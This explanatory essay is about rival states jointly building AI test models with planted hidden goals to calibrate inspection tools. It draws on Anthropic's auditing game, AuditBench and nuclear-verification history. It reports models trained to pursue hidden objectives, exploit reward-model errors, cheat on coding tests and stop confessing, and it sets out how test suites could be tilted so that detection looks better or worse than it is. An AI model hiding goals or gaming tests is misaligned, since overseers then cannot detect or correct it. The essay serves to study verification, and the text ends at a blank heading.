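# Incentives of rival states in building shared test models for AI inspection

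## What shared test models are and why rival states would need them

A shared test model is an AI model deliberately trained to have a hidden goal, so that two or more states can try their inspection methods on it and check the results against a known answer. The idea is part of research on how governments could verify agreements about AI. If two rival states agreed not to deploy models with hidden goals, such as a secret loyalty to one government or an aim picked up by accident in training, each would want to know whether the other's model had such a goal.

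A modern AI model is a neural network, which stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights. The weights contain no list of goals that inspectors could look up, so inspectors have to infer a model's goals from indirect evidence. Black-box tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools also use the weights or the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes as it processes an input. The term "inspection tool" covers both kinds, including a second AI model that investigates the first.

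All such tools make mistakes, and a mistake on a rival's model can go unnoticed. If A's tool finds nothing in B's model, A cannot tell whether the model is harmless or the tool missed something. Testing the tool on a model with a planted goal avoids this problem. A builder takes an existing model, the base model, trains it further until it pursues a chosen goal, and records that goal. An inspector who has not seen the record uses the tool to examine the resulting test model, and comparing the inspector's findings with the record shows whether the tool was right. The exercise also needs clean models, which have no planted goal, because otherwise a tool that flagged every model would appear accurate. The agreed collection of test models and clean models is the test suite.

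### Scoring an inspection tool

Two rates measure how well a tool works. Its detection rate is the share of test models whose planted goal it correctly identifies. Its false-alarm rate is the share of clean models it reports as having a hidden goal. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Tool reports a hidden goal | Tool reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models | 40 (planted goal correctly named) | 10 | 50 |
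| Clean models | 5 | 45 | 50 |

This tool has a detection rate of 40 in 50, or 80 percent, and a false-alarm rate of 5 in 50, or 10 percent. If a tool flagged a test model but identified the wrong goal, the result would count as a miss.

Calibration means measuring both rates on models with known contents, so that an inspector can interpret the tool's verdict on an unknown one. Say A believes, before any inspection, that one in five of B's models hides a goal. Among 100 such models the tool would find 16 of the 20 hidden goals and wrongly flag 8 of the 80 clean models, so two alarms in three would be correct. It would stay silent on 76 models, 4 of which hide a goal. In general, if *p* is the share of models that hide a goal, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that a model hides a goal although the tool reported nothing is

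*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Here that comes to 1 in 19. If the tool's real detection rate on B's models were 40 percent, the chance would be 1 in 7, but A would still believe it was 1 in 19. A suite of 50 test models also leaves the detection rate uncertain, since 40 successes are consistent with a true rate of about 67 to 89 percent at 95 percent confidence. More test models would narrow that range, but they would not help if detection were systematically easier on the test models than on the models B actually deploys.

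If A built its own suite in secret, the rates it measured would describe models that A's engineers had trained with A's methods and data, and B's models might hide a goal differently. B would also have little reason to accept an accusation based on a tool whose false-alarm rate it had never seen. A suite that both sides accept would in principle meet both objections. This case for sharing is an inference from the arithmetic. No rival states are known to have built such a suite, and what people know about planting and finding goals comes from inside AI laboratories.

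### The 2025 auditing game

The method is based on a blind auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran at the AI company Anthropic. In the game, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a "red" team trained a model with a hidden objective, and four "blue" teams investigated it without knowing how the red team had trained it.

The objective came from a weakness in a common training method. Developers often train a chatbot to give answers that score highly with a reward model, a second AI that imitates human judgement. The red team invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as scoring recipes higher for including chocolate, whatever the dish. The team first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic chatbot, on documents stating that reward models make these errors, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The finished model also exploited the other five,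 along with new ones that the researchers introduced at test time. These behaviours were connected only by the belief that reward models score them highly, so the researchers concluded that the model was pursuing high reward-model scores in general.

That check matters for any builder, because an answer key is useless if the model never acquired the planted goal. The red team's second problem was that the model readily revealed its goal, so they trained it never to give the reasons for its behaviour.

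Three of the blue teams received the model and a representative sample of its training data, while the fourth had no access to the data. The teams' access to the model also varied. After an open-ended investigation, each team was told about one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its root cause and list whatever else the model did for the same reason. The red team graded the reports on whether they traced the behaviour to errors in reward models and gave the full list of biases.

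Three teams succeeded, and the team without training data failed. Each successful team broke through by finding the very small part of the training data that described the biases. The best-performing team found it after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, a white-box technique that breaks a network's activity down into features a person can interpret. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training documents with the same query turned up the same material just as well. The white-box technique did better in a different set-up, which started from a chocolate recipe. A document search produced only more recipes, whereas the autoencoder showed that features about reward-model biases were active while the model wrote.

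Anthropic warned against drawing strong conclusions from one experiment with four teams, and pointed out that there may be no small set of documents that fully explains a real hidden goal. The result is also of limited use for calibration, because three out of four is a count of teams examining a single test model, not a detection rate. The game could not have produced a false-alarm rate either, since it included no clean model and the auditors knew from the start that something was wrong with the one they had. Later work, such as the AuditBench collection of test models, used many models instead of one.

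### When builder and examinee are rivals

In Anthropic's game, the red team chose the goal, trained the model, supplied the data and graded the answers. Anthropic could leave all of this to one group because everyone involved wanted an accurate score. If the red team had made the puzzle too easy, the company would have misled itself about how well its own tools worked.

Rival states lack that common interest. If B builds the test models that A uses to calibrate its tools, the builders work for the government A means to inspect. If A builds them, B has to trust A's account of how rarely A's tools flag a clean model. The information barrier in the auditing game doesn't help here, because it hid the answer from the auditors but did not check the builder. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, observe that outside evaluations of AI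 models now rest almost entirely on trust that developers are not acting as adversaries. They mean the developer of the model being evaluated, but by inference the same worry applies to whoever builds the test models.

The only team that failed in 2025 had no access to the training data, which suggests how much a builder's choices could matter. Anthropic judged that this access had proved crucial, although the teams' access to the model also differed, so the missing data may not explain the whole failure. A state would also be slow to give a rival its training data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists training data, model weights and algorithms as highly sensitive information, and notes that verification methods have historically had to avoid leaking such information to be politically acceptable.

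### What the verification proposals cover

Baker and colleagues examine how a state could establish which models, data and code a rival has used in large-scale AI work. They propose six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, and two use devices attached to the chips, which are network taps and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. These layers would let a state run the tests it wants on the right model. The protocols assume that a suite of evaluations already exists, and Baker and colleagues note that even a perfect suite would fail if a state could not run it confidentially or did not know about a hidden model. They also leave open which organisations should carry out the protocols.

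In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues sort possible agreements into five types, from sharing knowledge to regulating AI development and deployment. They think states could verify rules on computation in data centres after about five years of serious effort. They advise states to build verification systems in the open but keep at least some test content secret, with each major state holding evaluations it never shows to anyone. The secrecy is needed because a rival can train a model to pass a test it has seen.

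The Oxford report also considers who would check the evaluators. Its example is a secret test whose real purpose is to find out whether a military model recognises a certain camouflage pattern, which would expose a weakness in the rival's forces. The report suggests remedies that include using assessors from neutral states and comparing private evaluations from many parties, with a closer look wherever the results diverge. Such a comparison could expose a tool that disagrees with all the others, but if the tools agree and are wrong, only testing them on models with known contents would reveal the error. Harack and colleagues also warn that a state could lock a model's dangerous capabilities behind a password, and that attempts to uncover them may fail without a clear understanding of how the model works internally. The report does not cover techniques for gaining that understanding.

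Scher and Thiergart come closest to addressing the problem of calibration. They divide the evaluation of a rival's model into three tasks: confirming that it is the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and making sure that the evaluation measures what it should. They regard the second task as mostly a matter of narrow technical problems and the third as a long-term scientific undertaking. In 2024 they judged that existing evaluations could not assess propensity, which is what a model is inclined to do rather than what it can do, and which includes the pursuit of a hidden goal.

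They also suggest that states might jointly build an "evaluations bot", an AI system that both sides trust to examine a model with full access and to pass on only a result that reveals no secrets. They roughly estimate that AI systems of this type would take one to four years to develop. Neither state could sensibly rely on this inspection tool before learning how often it misses a model's goal or reports one the model doesn't have, and the states would need test models to find out. None of these three discussions of evaluation specifies who would build the test models.

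### US-China talks at the end of 2026

Scher and Thiergart ask how the governments of the United States and China could check each other's compliance. The two governments have begun to talk about AI risks. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported on 26 September that they had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents after a three-day summit in Washington, and that the meeting had brought no major breakthroughs.

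The closest either side has come to discussing test models is a remark by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in New York on 10 November about a new bilateral dialogue on "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred word for AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two sides expect to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

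Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), relaying China's state news agency, reported that Xi called for joint work to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The details of the September incident channel were still open that day, according to Veja's Brazilian report *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had separately agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement. On the same trip, Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist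 regulation" of AI. The two presidents were expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Exchanging best practices requires much less cooperation than building a joint test suite. Each government can describe how its developers test their own models, leave out whatever it wants to keep private, and never show the other a model. To build a suite together, the two would have to agree on base models and the goals to plant in them, decide who sees the training data, let each other's tools run on the resulting models, and accept a common score. Bessent's remark commits neither side to any of that. The closest precedent is the 1988 nuclear experiment in which American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites.

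## What each state gains by tilting the test

If two rival states inspect each other's AI models, each wants tools that find hidden goals in the other's models but could prefer tools that miss any in its own. Both would use the detection rates from a shared test suite to decide how far to trust a clean verdict and how risky cheating would be. A state that helps build the suite therefore has several reasons to tilt it, some of which conflict.

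These motives are inferences from the states' positions. The closest historical case to check them against is a 1980s argument about how accurately the United States could measure Soviet nuclear tests.

### How the mix of goals decides the score

Suppose states A and B have developed tools A and B, respectively, and hidden goals come in two types. Type 1 goals show up in a model's ordinary answers if an inspector asks enough questions. Type 2 goals stay dormant until the model receives a secret trigger phrase. Tool A finds 80 percent of type 1 goals and 20 percent of type 2 goals, while tool B finds 50 percent of each. These figures are hypothetical, but real tools' detection rates also depend on how the builder planted the goal.

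If *s* is the share of test models with a type 1 goal, tool A's detection rate on the whole suite is 0.8*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*). Tool B's rate is 50 percent whatever the mix.

| Share of type 1 goals in the suite | Tool A's detection rate | Tool B's detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 32% | 50% |

Every figure in the table is accurate. The builder has only chosen how many models of each type to make, without interfering with a tool. If A built the suite in the top row and B built the one in the bottom row, tool A would have a builder advantage of 36 percentage points and tool B would have none.

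Including equal numbers of each type in the suite is also a choice of weights, though it may look neutral. To get the right detection rate, A would need to match the mix of goals in B's models, which A doesn't know. If B knows how the tools perform, it can also pick whichever type the inspector's tool handles worst. Against tool A, B would pick type 2 and face a detection rate of 20 percent. Tool B has no such weak spot. An average over the two types hides this difference, however carefully the states negotiate the weights.

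### Getting its own tool adopted

State A would push for the suite with 80 percent type 1 goals, on which tool A wins by 18 points. If both states then accepted tool A as their standard, A's inspectors would work with software they understand and can repair. A would also know the weak spots of the tool B's inspectors use on A's models.

A would also have a security reason to prefer its own tool, because it would not have to run a rival's software on its most secret systems. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that a state could use joint development of verification methods to insert hidden "verification backdoors" that would later let it feign compliance. The paper suggests developing such methods in the open and paying large rewards to people who find flaws. A state that feared a backdoor might sincerely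 prefer its own tool even if it suspected the rival's was better.

There is some precedent in technical standard-setting, where Bucknall and colleagues report that governments and companies tend to pursue their own interests. They cite a World Trade Organization agreement that requires countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones. In practice, they write, the rule gives Chinese actors cover to impose certain telecommunications standards on foreign companies in China, when Chinese actors had largely pushed those standards through themselves. They add that this kind of misuse is the exception and that the most influential standards bodies still work well. The example is therefore better evidence that states have a motive to tilt standards than that they usually succeed in doing so.

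### Making a weak tool look strong

State B might also accept A's suite if B plans to hide goals in its models and knows that tool A misses most goals of type 2. B would then benefit if A relied on tool A, and a suite that scores the tool at 68 percent encourages A to do so. The two states could agree on this suite even though neither had an interest in its accuracy, so their agreement would be poor evidence that the suite was good.

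The cost to A appears when it interprets a clean verdict. Take the same starting belief as in the earlier example, that 20 percent of B's models hide a goal, and the same false-alarm rate of 10 percent. At a detection rate of 68 percent, the risk that remains after a clean verdict is

0.2 × 0.32 / (0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.064 / 0.784,

or about 8 percent. If B uses only type 2 goals, the real detection rate is 20 percent and the risk becomes 0.16 / 0.88, or about 18 percent. A would believe that the inspection had cut its risk by more than half, when the risk had barely moved from the original 20 percent.

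### When inspection deters cheating

Inspection can also discourage B from hiding a goal in the first place. Rudolf Avenhaus, Morton Canty and others have studied this effect using inspection games, a branch of game theory with many applications to arms control. *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines a violation as deterred by inspections if the inspected party can expect to gain less from breaking the rules than from keeping them.

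Let *g* be what B gains from a hidden goal that A never finds, and let *p* now stand for what B loses if A finds it. If keeping the rules brings B neither gain nor loss, and A finds a hidden goal with probability *d*, then hiding one brings B on average

(1 − *d*)*g* − *dp*.

This is positive, and B does better by cheating, whenever *d* is below *g*/(*g* + *p*). With *g* = 1 and *p* = 2, the threshold is one third. A detection rate of 68 percent would deter B, who would expect to lose about 1.04 by cheating. But tool A's actual rate against type 2 goals is 20 percent, at which B would expect to gain 0.4. Tool B detects both types at a rate of 50 percent, which would deter cheating with either, although the tool came second on A's suite.

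A passenger deciding whether to buy a ticket faces the same choice, which *Applications of Inspection Games* analyses for a public transport network. If a ticket costs 3 euros and the fine is 60, for example, a fare dodger saves 3 euros when nobody checks and loses 57 when somebody does. Buying a ticket is cheaper on average once inspectors check more than one journey in twenty.

For AI inspection the simple threshold is probably too low, because a state that keeps the rules still risks a false accusation. If a false accusation harms the state as much as a correct one, the threshold rises to (*g* + *fp*)/(*g* + *p*), where *f* is the false-alarm rate. A false-alarm rate of 10 percent raises it from 33 to 40 percent. A may also be unable to examine every model. If it could inspect only half of them, chosen at random, its chance of finding a hidden goal would fall from 68 to 34 percent. *Timely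 inspection and deterrence* deals with agreements under which detection has to come within a critical period, and finding a hidden goal after B had put the model to work might be too late.

A heavier penalty (a larger *p*) lowers the threshold, but it may not make up for a weak tool. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that heavier penalties for crime could offset a lower chance of detection. As Spengler recounts, the political scientist George Tsebelis showed that Becker's result holds only if that chance is fixed from outside. In an inspection agreement, the inspector decides how hard to look based on its own costs and benefits. A flattering score could reduce that effort if A took the 68 percent at face value and stopped trying to improve its tool.

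### Making inspection look hopeless

A state that wants to avoid inspection altogether would gain by tilting the suite so that inspection tools score low. On the suite with 20 percent type 1 goals, tool A scores 32 percent, just under the threshold of one third. State B could use these correct figures to argue that tool A would deter nobody, and that letting inspectors near its models would expose its secrets without any benefit. Tool B scores a steady 50 percent, which would undermine this argument, so state B would have a reason to leave its own tool out of the trial.

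Some states would have more to gain from this than others. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor their largest AI training runs. He thinks both could want it if neither expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a large lead could become decisive, the leading country would have no incentive to take part. The same reasoning should apply to inspections for hidden goals, though the leading country might still agree to them if it feared its rival's models more than it valued its own privacy.

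This tilt is hard to expose because an honest inspector would also ask for difficult test models. If B insists on a suite full of type 2 goals, it may be trying to discredit tool A, or it may be worried that A's models contain such goals, and the suite would look the same either way. A could learn more from B's reaction to a better tool. B would welcome a tool that found type 2 goals if it wanted inspection to work, but would look for a type 3 that the tool couldn't find if it wanted to avoid inspection.

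### Keeping the best methods secret

A realistic suite would include goals concealed by the best available methods. But once B hands over a test model made with its best method, A's engineers can study it and learn to find goals hidden that way. Submitting the best inspection tool carries a similar risk, because the rival can learn what the tool misses. Each state therefore has a reason to contribute its second-best methods. The measured detection rate could then be too high or too low, depending on whether the states held back more on concealment or on detection.

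Bucknall and colleagues assess how much rivals would give away by cooperating on four areas of AI safety. They consider it less risky to research verification mechanisms or write shared protocols than to work together on infrastructure or evaluations. They define verification as confirming or refuting a claim about a system, such as that a developer trained a model on a given dataset. They distinguish this from working out what data the developer used without a claim to check, which they compare to evaluation. Searching for an unknown hidden goal resembles that second task, which suggests that a shared test suite belongs with the riskier kind of cooperation.

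Evaluations can leak useful information to a rival in several ways. Evaluators use elicitation techniques to get the best performance from a model, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own systems. Asking a model to "think step by step", for instance, began as a way to get better answers, and some developers have since built it into their products. A precise measure of a dangerous capability can also guide someone who is trying to create that capability. Similarly, a test suite for measuring how well hidden goals are detected would also help a state practice concealing them. Joint testing exercises may also require each side to give the other privileged access to its models and testing systems, which a hostile partner could compromise.

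Rivals can avoid some of these leaks. Bucknall and colleagues suggest rivals work on less sensitive subjects, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content. They also point to early demonstrations of testing environments that keep test data private. A suite about hidden loyalties could hardly avoid sensitive subjects, but it could use artificial goals with no military meaning, though this would make it somewhat less realistic.

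Daley worries that a state that fears espionage will restrict what inspectors may see, leaving more uncertainty about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement will then use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive inspection, which will increase the fear of espionage. He adds that a state must consider what a rival could infer from stored data with future AI systems as well as present ones. He is writing about records of computing use, but the point applies more strongly to test models. If B gave A the weights of a test model, A could keep them and re-examine them with every better tool it developed.

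Daley recommends "filterability", his term for separating evidence of compliance from everything else inspectors might learn, and letting the inspected state check what the inspectors collected and kept. He considers it unproven against a hostile state.

### The interest both states share

Both states would also gain from inspection tools that work. A model can acquire a hidden goal by accident in training, and an insider could plant one without the government's knowledge. A state would want to find such a goal in its own models, and it would probably also want its rival to find one in any model that controlled something dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. This lowered the risk of accidental escalation for both countries, and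 the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

A state can satisfy this shared interest in accuracy privately, which weakens it as a safeguard. State A could keep its own accurate suite, learn that tool A finds only 20 percent of type 2 goals, and guard its models accordingly, while the joint suite still showed 68 percent. The interest in accuracy should be strongest for accidental goals, which neither state wants, and weakest for goals that a state might plant deliberately.

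### The dispute over seismic accuracy, 1982–1990

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear explosions to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty was still unratified in the 1980s, but both governments said they were observing the limit. American analysts checked Soviet compliance by measuring the seismic waves from each explosion from outside the Soviet Union. They converted the measurements into yields using a formula derived from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

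The analysts had in effect calibrated their formula on the American test site in Nevada and were using it on the Soviet one. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of a seismic wave, whereas the cold, solid rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it strongly. Without a correction, the formula therefore overstated the size of Soviet explosions. The error could be large even for American tests. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska in 1965.

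In 1977 a scientific panel advising the US Air Force's monitoring centre accepted that the estimates of Soviet yields needed correcting, but recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested. It wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet explosion. As a result, tests near the 150-kiloton limit could look like violations, and from 1981 until 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" breaches. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests might have central estimates above the limit, depending on the method. About as many American tests exceeded it when measured the same way. This scatter was what one would expect if both countries were complying.

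Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials misrepresented the uncertainty in these measurements so that the United States could continue testing. Their clearest example is the "factor of two", which meant that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. In 1987 a Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons "may have, with 95 percent probability" a yield as high as 300. In fact, a 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that the chance of three such explosions all appearing legal was about one in 64,000.

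The study also explains that a cheat can exploit systematic error but not random error. Random error varies unpredictably from one test to the next, so a 200-kiloton explosion might be measured at 150 or 250. Systematic error has the same direction each time, so a state that knows the direction can plan for it. In an AI test suite, the uncertainty from having only 50 test models is random, so B cannot base a plan on it. The gap between tool A's 68 percent on the suite and its 20 percent on type 2 goals is systematic, and B can exploit it every time it trains a model.

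The Reagan administration wanted to replace remote seismology with CORRTEX, an American method in which the shock wave from an explosion crushes a cable in a hole about ten metres away. The speed of the shock wave indicates the yield. Based on four experiments in Nevada, the administration predicted that CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites. The prediction covered only explosions above 50 kilotons in rock types American testers already knew, and van der Vink and Paine write that officials often omitted the rock condition in public. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, noted that nobody appeared to have comprehensively reviewed the method's accuracy.

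A factor of 1.3 nevertheless became the new standard for adequate verification. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that many people believed the government had chosen the figure because CORRTEX could meet it. Such a choice would be close to what state A does when it picks the suite on which tool A wins.

CORRTEX also suited officials who wanted to keep testing. It needs a cable beside the bomb, so it cannot detect a secret explosion or help police a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post at the Defense Department, wrote in 1988 that some people in government saw these limitations as virtues, because time spent on CORRTEX would help stave off demands for a ban. In 1987 the White House also rejected a proposal to put 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from there. The Soviet Union reportedly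 pressed for talks on a complete ban and emphasised seismic methods. Each government thus promoted the measuring tool that fitted its policy.

The motive to avoid limits may have belonged to particular institutions rather than a whole state. Van der Vink and Paine blame a conflict of interest inside the US government, where the institutions that judged whether a treaty was verifiable also opposed further restrictions on testing. They speculate that Soviet weapons scientists may have welcomed CORRTEX for the same reason. If AI laboratories or defence ministries built the test models, officials on both sides could likewise want a suite that made inspection look impractical.

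Secrecy played a smaller part than one might expect. Lamb explains that CORRTEX would bring foreign personnel to a test site for about ten weeks before each explosion, and that its cables could pick up an electromagnetic pulse containing sensitive information about the bomb's design. American engineers designed the recorders not to capture this information, and the US government decided it could accept Soviet monitors in Nevada. This suggests that a government may be willing to solve the security problems of a tool it wants.

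### The other side's case

The administration openly opposed a complete ban. It said that the United States would need some nuclear testing as long as it and its allies relied on nuclear weapons to deter aggression, and that a ban remained a long-term objective. An official could hold that view and also sincerely doubt the seismic estimates.

There were good grounds for doubt. The United States had never calibrated its formula with explosions of known yield at the Soviet sites. The treaty provided for an exchange of data after ratification but gave neither side a way to check the yields the other reported, and the Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that many experts questioned the value of unchecked data. On-site measurement would have dealt with that problem. Lamb, who was sceptical of the administration's claims, thought CORRTEX could be slightly more precise than the best seismic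 methods if the Soviet sites remained uncalibrated. He also listed greater openness, stronger deterrence and the principle of on-site inspection among its possible benefits. The cautious correction of 1977 also had a rationale, since a monitoring agency may reasonably consider a missed violation worse than a false alarm.

The critics' accounts also overlap. Van der Vink directed the congressional study, and Lamb did some of his analysis for it. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had helped set up seismic stations around the Soviet test site. Their case is strongest on the factor of two, where anyone can check the arithmetic, and on the refusal to collect data that would have settled the argument. It is weaker on intent, which they infer partly from unnamed White House officials and Gaffney's description of his former colleagues. The two governments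 set up the 1988 test-site experiment, the Joint Verification Experiment, to compare the methods each side favoured.

Better measurements could not have settled how much accuracy was enough. The Office of Technology Assessment compares a treaty to a rule against crossing a frozen river. How thin the ice must be to keep people off it depends on how deep the water is and what they could gain on the far bank. The gain corresponds to *g* in the deterrence formula and the depth to *p*, and no test suite measures either. With *g* = 1 and *p* = 2, tool B's detection rate of 50 percent is enough to deter cheating. If an opponent of inspection persuaded the negotiators that *g* was 4, the required detection rate would rise to two thirds, and tool B would fail with the same score.

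## What makes a planted goal easy or hard to find

Tool A's detection rates of 80 and 20 percent were hypothetical, but researchers have measured a gap almost as wide between test models that had the same planted behaviours and differed only in their training.

### How AuditBench planted and hid behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models and had an AI investigator examine each one with a range of tools. Every model started as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chatbot whose weights Meta has published, and was trained to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular situations. One model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

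The builders planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the assistant had shown the behaviour. They trained others on 6,000 conversations, half showing the behaviour and half ordinary chat.

Many of the models then confessed when asked. In a March 2026 post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported confession rates of about 51 percent for document-trained models and 9 percent for conversation-trained ones. They therefore trained every model not to confess, again in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used only good examples, from which another AI had edited out the confessions. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. After KTO, confession rates fell to about 2 percent for document-trained models and 1 percent for conversation-trained ones. Combining the two ways of planting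 with the two ways of preventing confession gave four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

### What the investigator found

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the test model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had an extra tool. At the end it submitted up to ten guesses, and a second AI judged whether any of them correctly described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each set-up 16 times on each of the 56 models, for a total of 11,648 investigations. The table gives the success rates across all the models for the best tools, the weakest and some in between.

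| Investigator's tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper AI writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper AI | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it, with a helper AI | 51.6% |
| Plain conversation only | 35.5% |
| The first three techniques without a helper AI | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
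| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest (white-box) | 22.3% |

These averages don't show the effect of the builders' choices. The average success rate across tools was 51.3 percent on document-trained models with supervised training against confessing, but 22.2 percent on conversation-trained models with KTO, even though both sets had the same 14 behaviours. In the earlier deterrence example, a tool had to detect one goal in three to make cheating unprofitable. The average tool would meet that threshold only on the easier, document-trained set.

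Results for the best tool, text continuation with a helper, varied even more by model type. It reached 86.6 percent on the easiest type and 82.6 percent on document-trained models with KTO. Each of the four types had the same number of models and runs, so its average on the two conversation-trained types must have been about 31 percent. On the hardest type, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than plain conversation, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

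Text continuation gives a model the beginning of a document and lets it write the rest. It probably did so well on the document-trained models because they had just learned to predict documents about the behaviour. A high score on these models therefore partly measures how well the tool recovers training material. Recovering training material also helped the successful teams in the 2025 auditing game. The tool would lose this advantage if the hidden goal had not been trained in with such documents.

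How much white-box tools helped also depended on how the builder trained the model. On the easiest models, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with supervised training against confessing, and on both types of KTO model they did 3 to 4 points worse than plain conversation. A builder could therefore make access to a rival's activations look valuable or useless by changing the training method, without changing the planted goals.

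The ranking of plain conversation and Petri's reports would also depend on the mix of behaviours, as it did for tools A and B. With plain conversation, the investigator identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but identified its habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. With Petri's reports, the investigator identified the first behaviour in 37 runs and the second in 41.

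An extra tool can lower the detection rate if the investigator uses it badly. Altering a model's activations to make it more honest often led it to admit to faults it didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. In other runs, the investigator failed to interpret good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a white-box tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic coding questions. Because the detection rate depends on both the tool and the investigator, a state that tested its tools with a weak investigator could underestimate them.

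### What AuditBench cannot measure

AuditBench gives no false-alarm rate. All 56 models under investigation had a planted behaviour, and the investigator's instructions said so. The untrained Llama model served as a baseline for checking that training had instilled the behaviours, but the investigator never had to decide whether that model had a planted behaviour.

The scoring also did not penalize wrong guesses. An investigator could make nine false accusations and still succeed with the tenth, whereas an inspector who sent a rival government ten suspicions about a clean model would cause a dispute. Sheshadri and colleagues add that they did not remove the base model's existing quirks, so an investigator could find a real fault and get no credit for it. Because the investigator was never allowed to return a clean verdict, the 58.0 percent cannot simply be used in the earlier formula for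 the risk that remains after such a verdict.

That figure is also no longer the best result. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on that trains a model to report behaviours it has learned. It outperformed all the tools in the original comparison, and in 50 of the 56 cases it got the model to state the planted behaviour at least some of the time. *Pando* (2026) points out that AuditBench makes it hard to tell what white-box tools contribute. Investigators may ask as many questions as they like, so persistent questioning can often draw out the hidden information.

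### Honest builders also change the difficulty

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their first KTO models carried on after finishing an answer and wrote the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts checked, because an average of 11.2 percent of the training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. The overall results changed little, and the figure for plain conversation was about 37 percent in the March post and 35.5 percent in the corrected paper.

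A planted behaviour may also be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compares 13 AuditBench models with the untrained Qwen3-14B, a smaller base model on which Sheshadri and colleagues had also released the suite. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of the estimated gap between its rate and the untrained model's had to exceed 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 met these criteria, which the researchers had fixed in advance. A suite that included the other six would mark tools down for missing behaviours that the models hardly showed.

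Two builders can also produce models of different difficulty from nearly the same plan. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used Llama to rebuild the model from Anthropic's 2025 auditing game. They kept the same invented documents about reward-model errors but simplified the later training. Two black-box techniques had partly worked on the original model. Asking it to write the user's side of a conversation revealed information about those errors in 1.2 percent of samples, and having it complete a third-person description of the assistant did so in 11.4 percent. On the rebuilt model, both rates fell to almost zero. The base model and the training had both changed, so the comparison cannot show which made the difference.

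### Traces of narrow retraining

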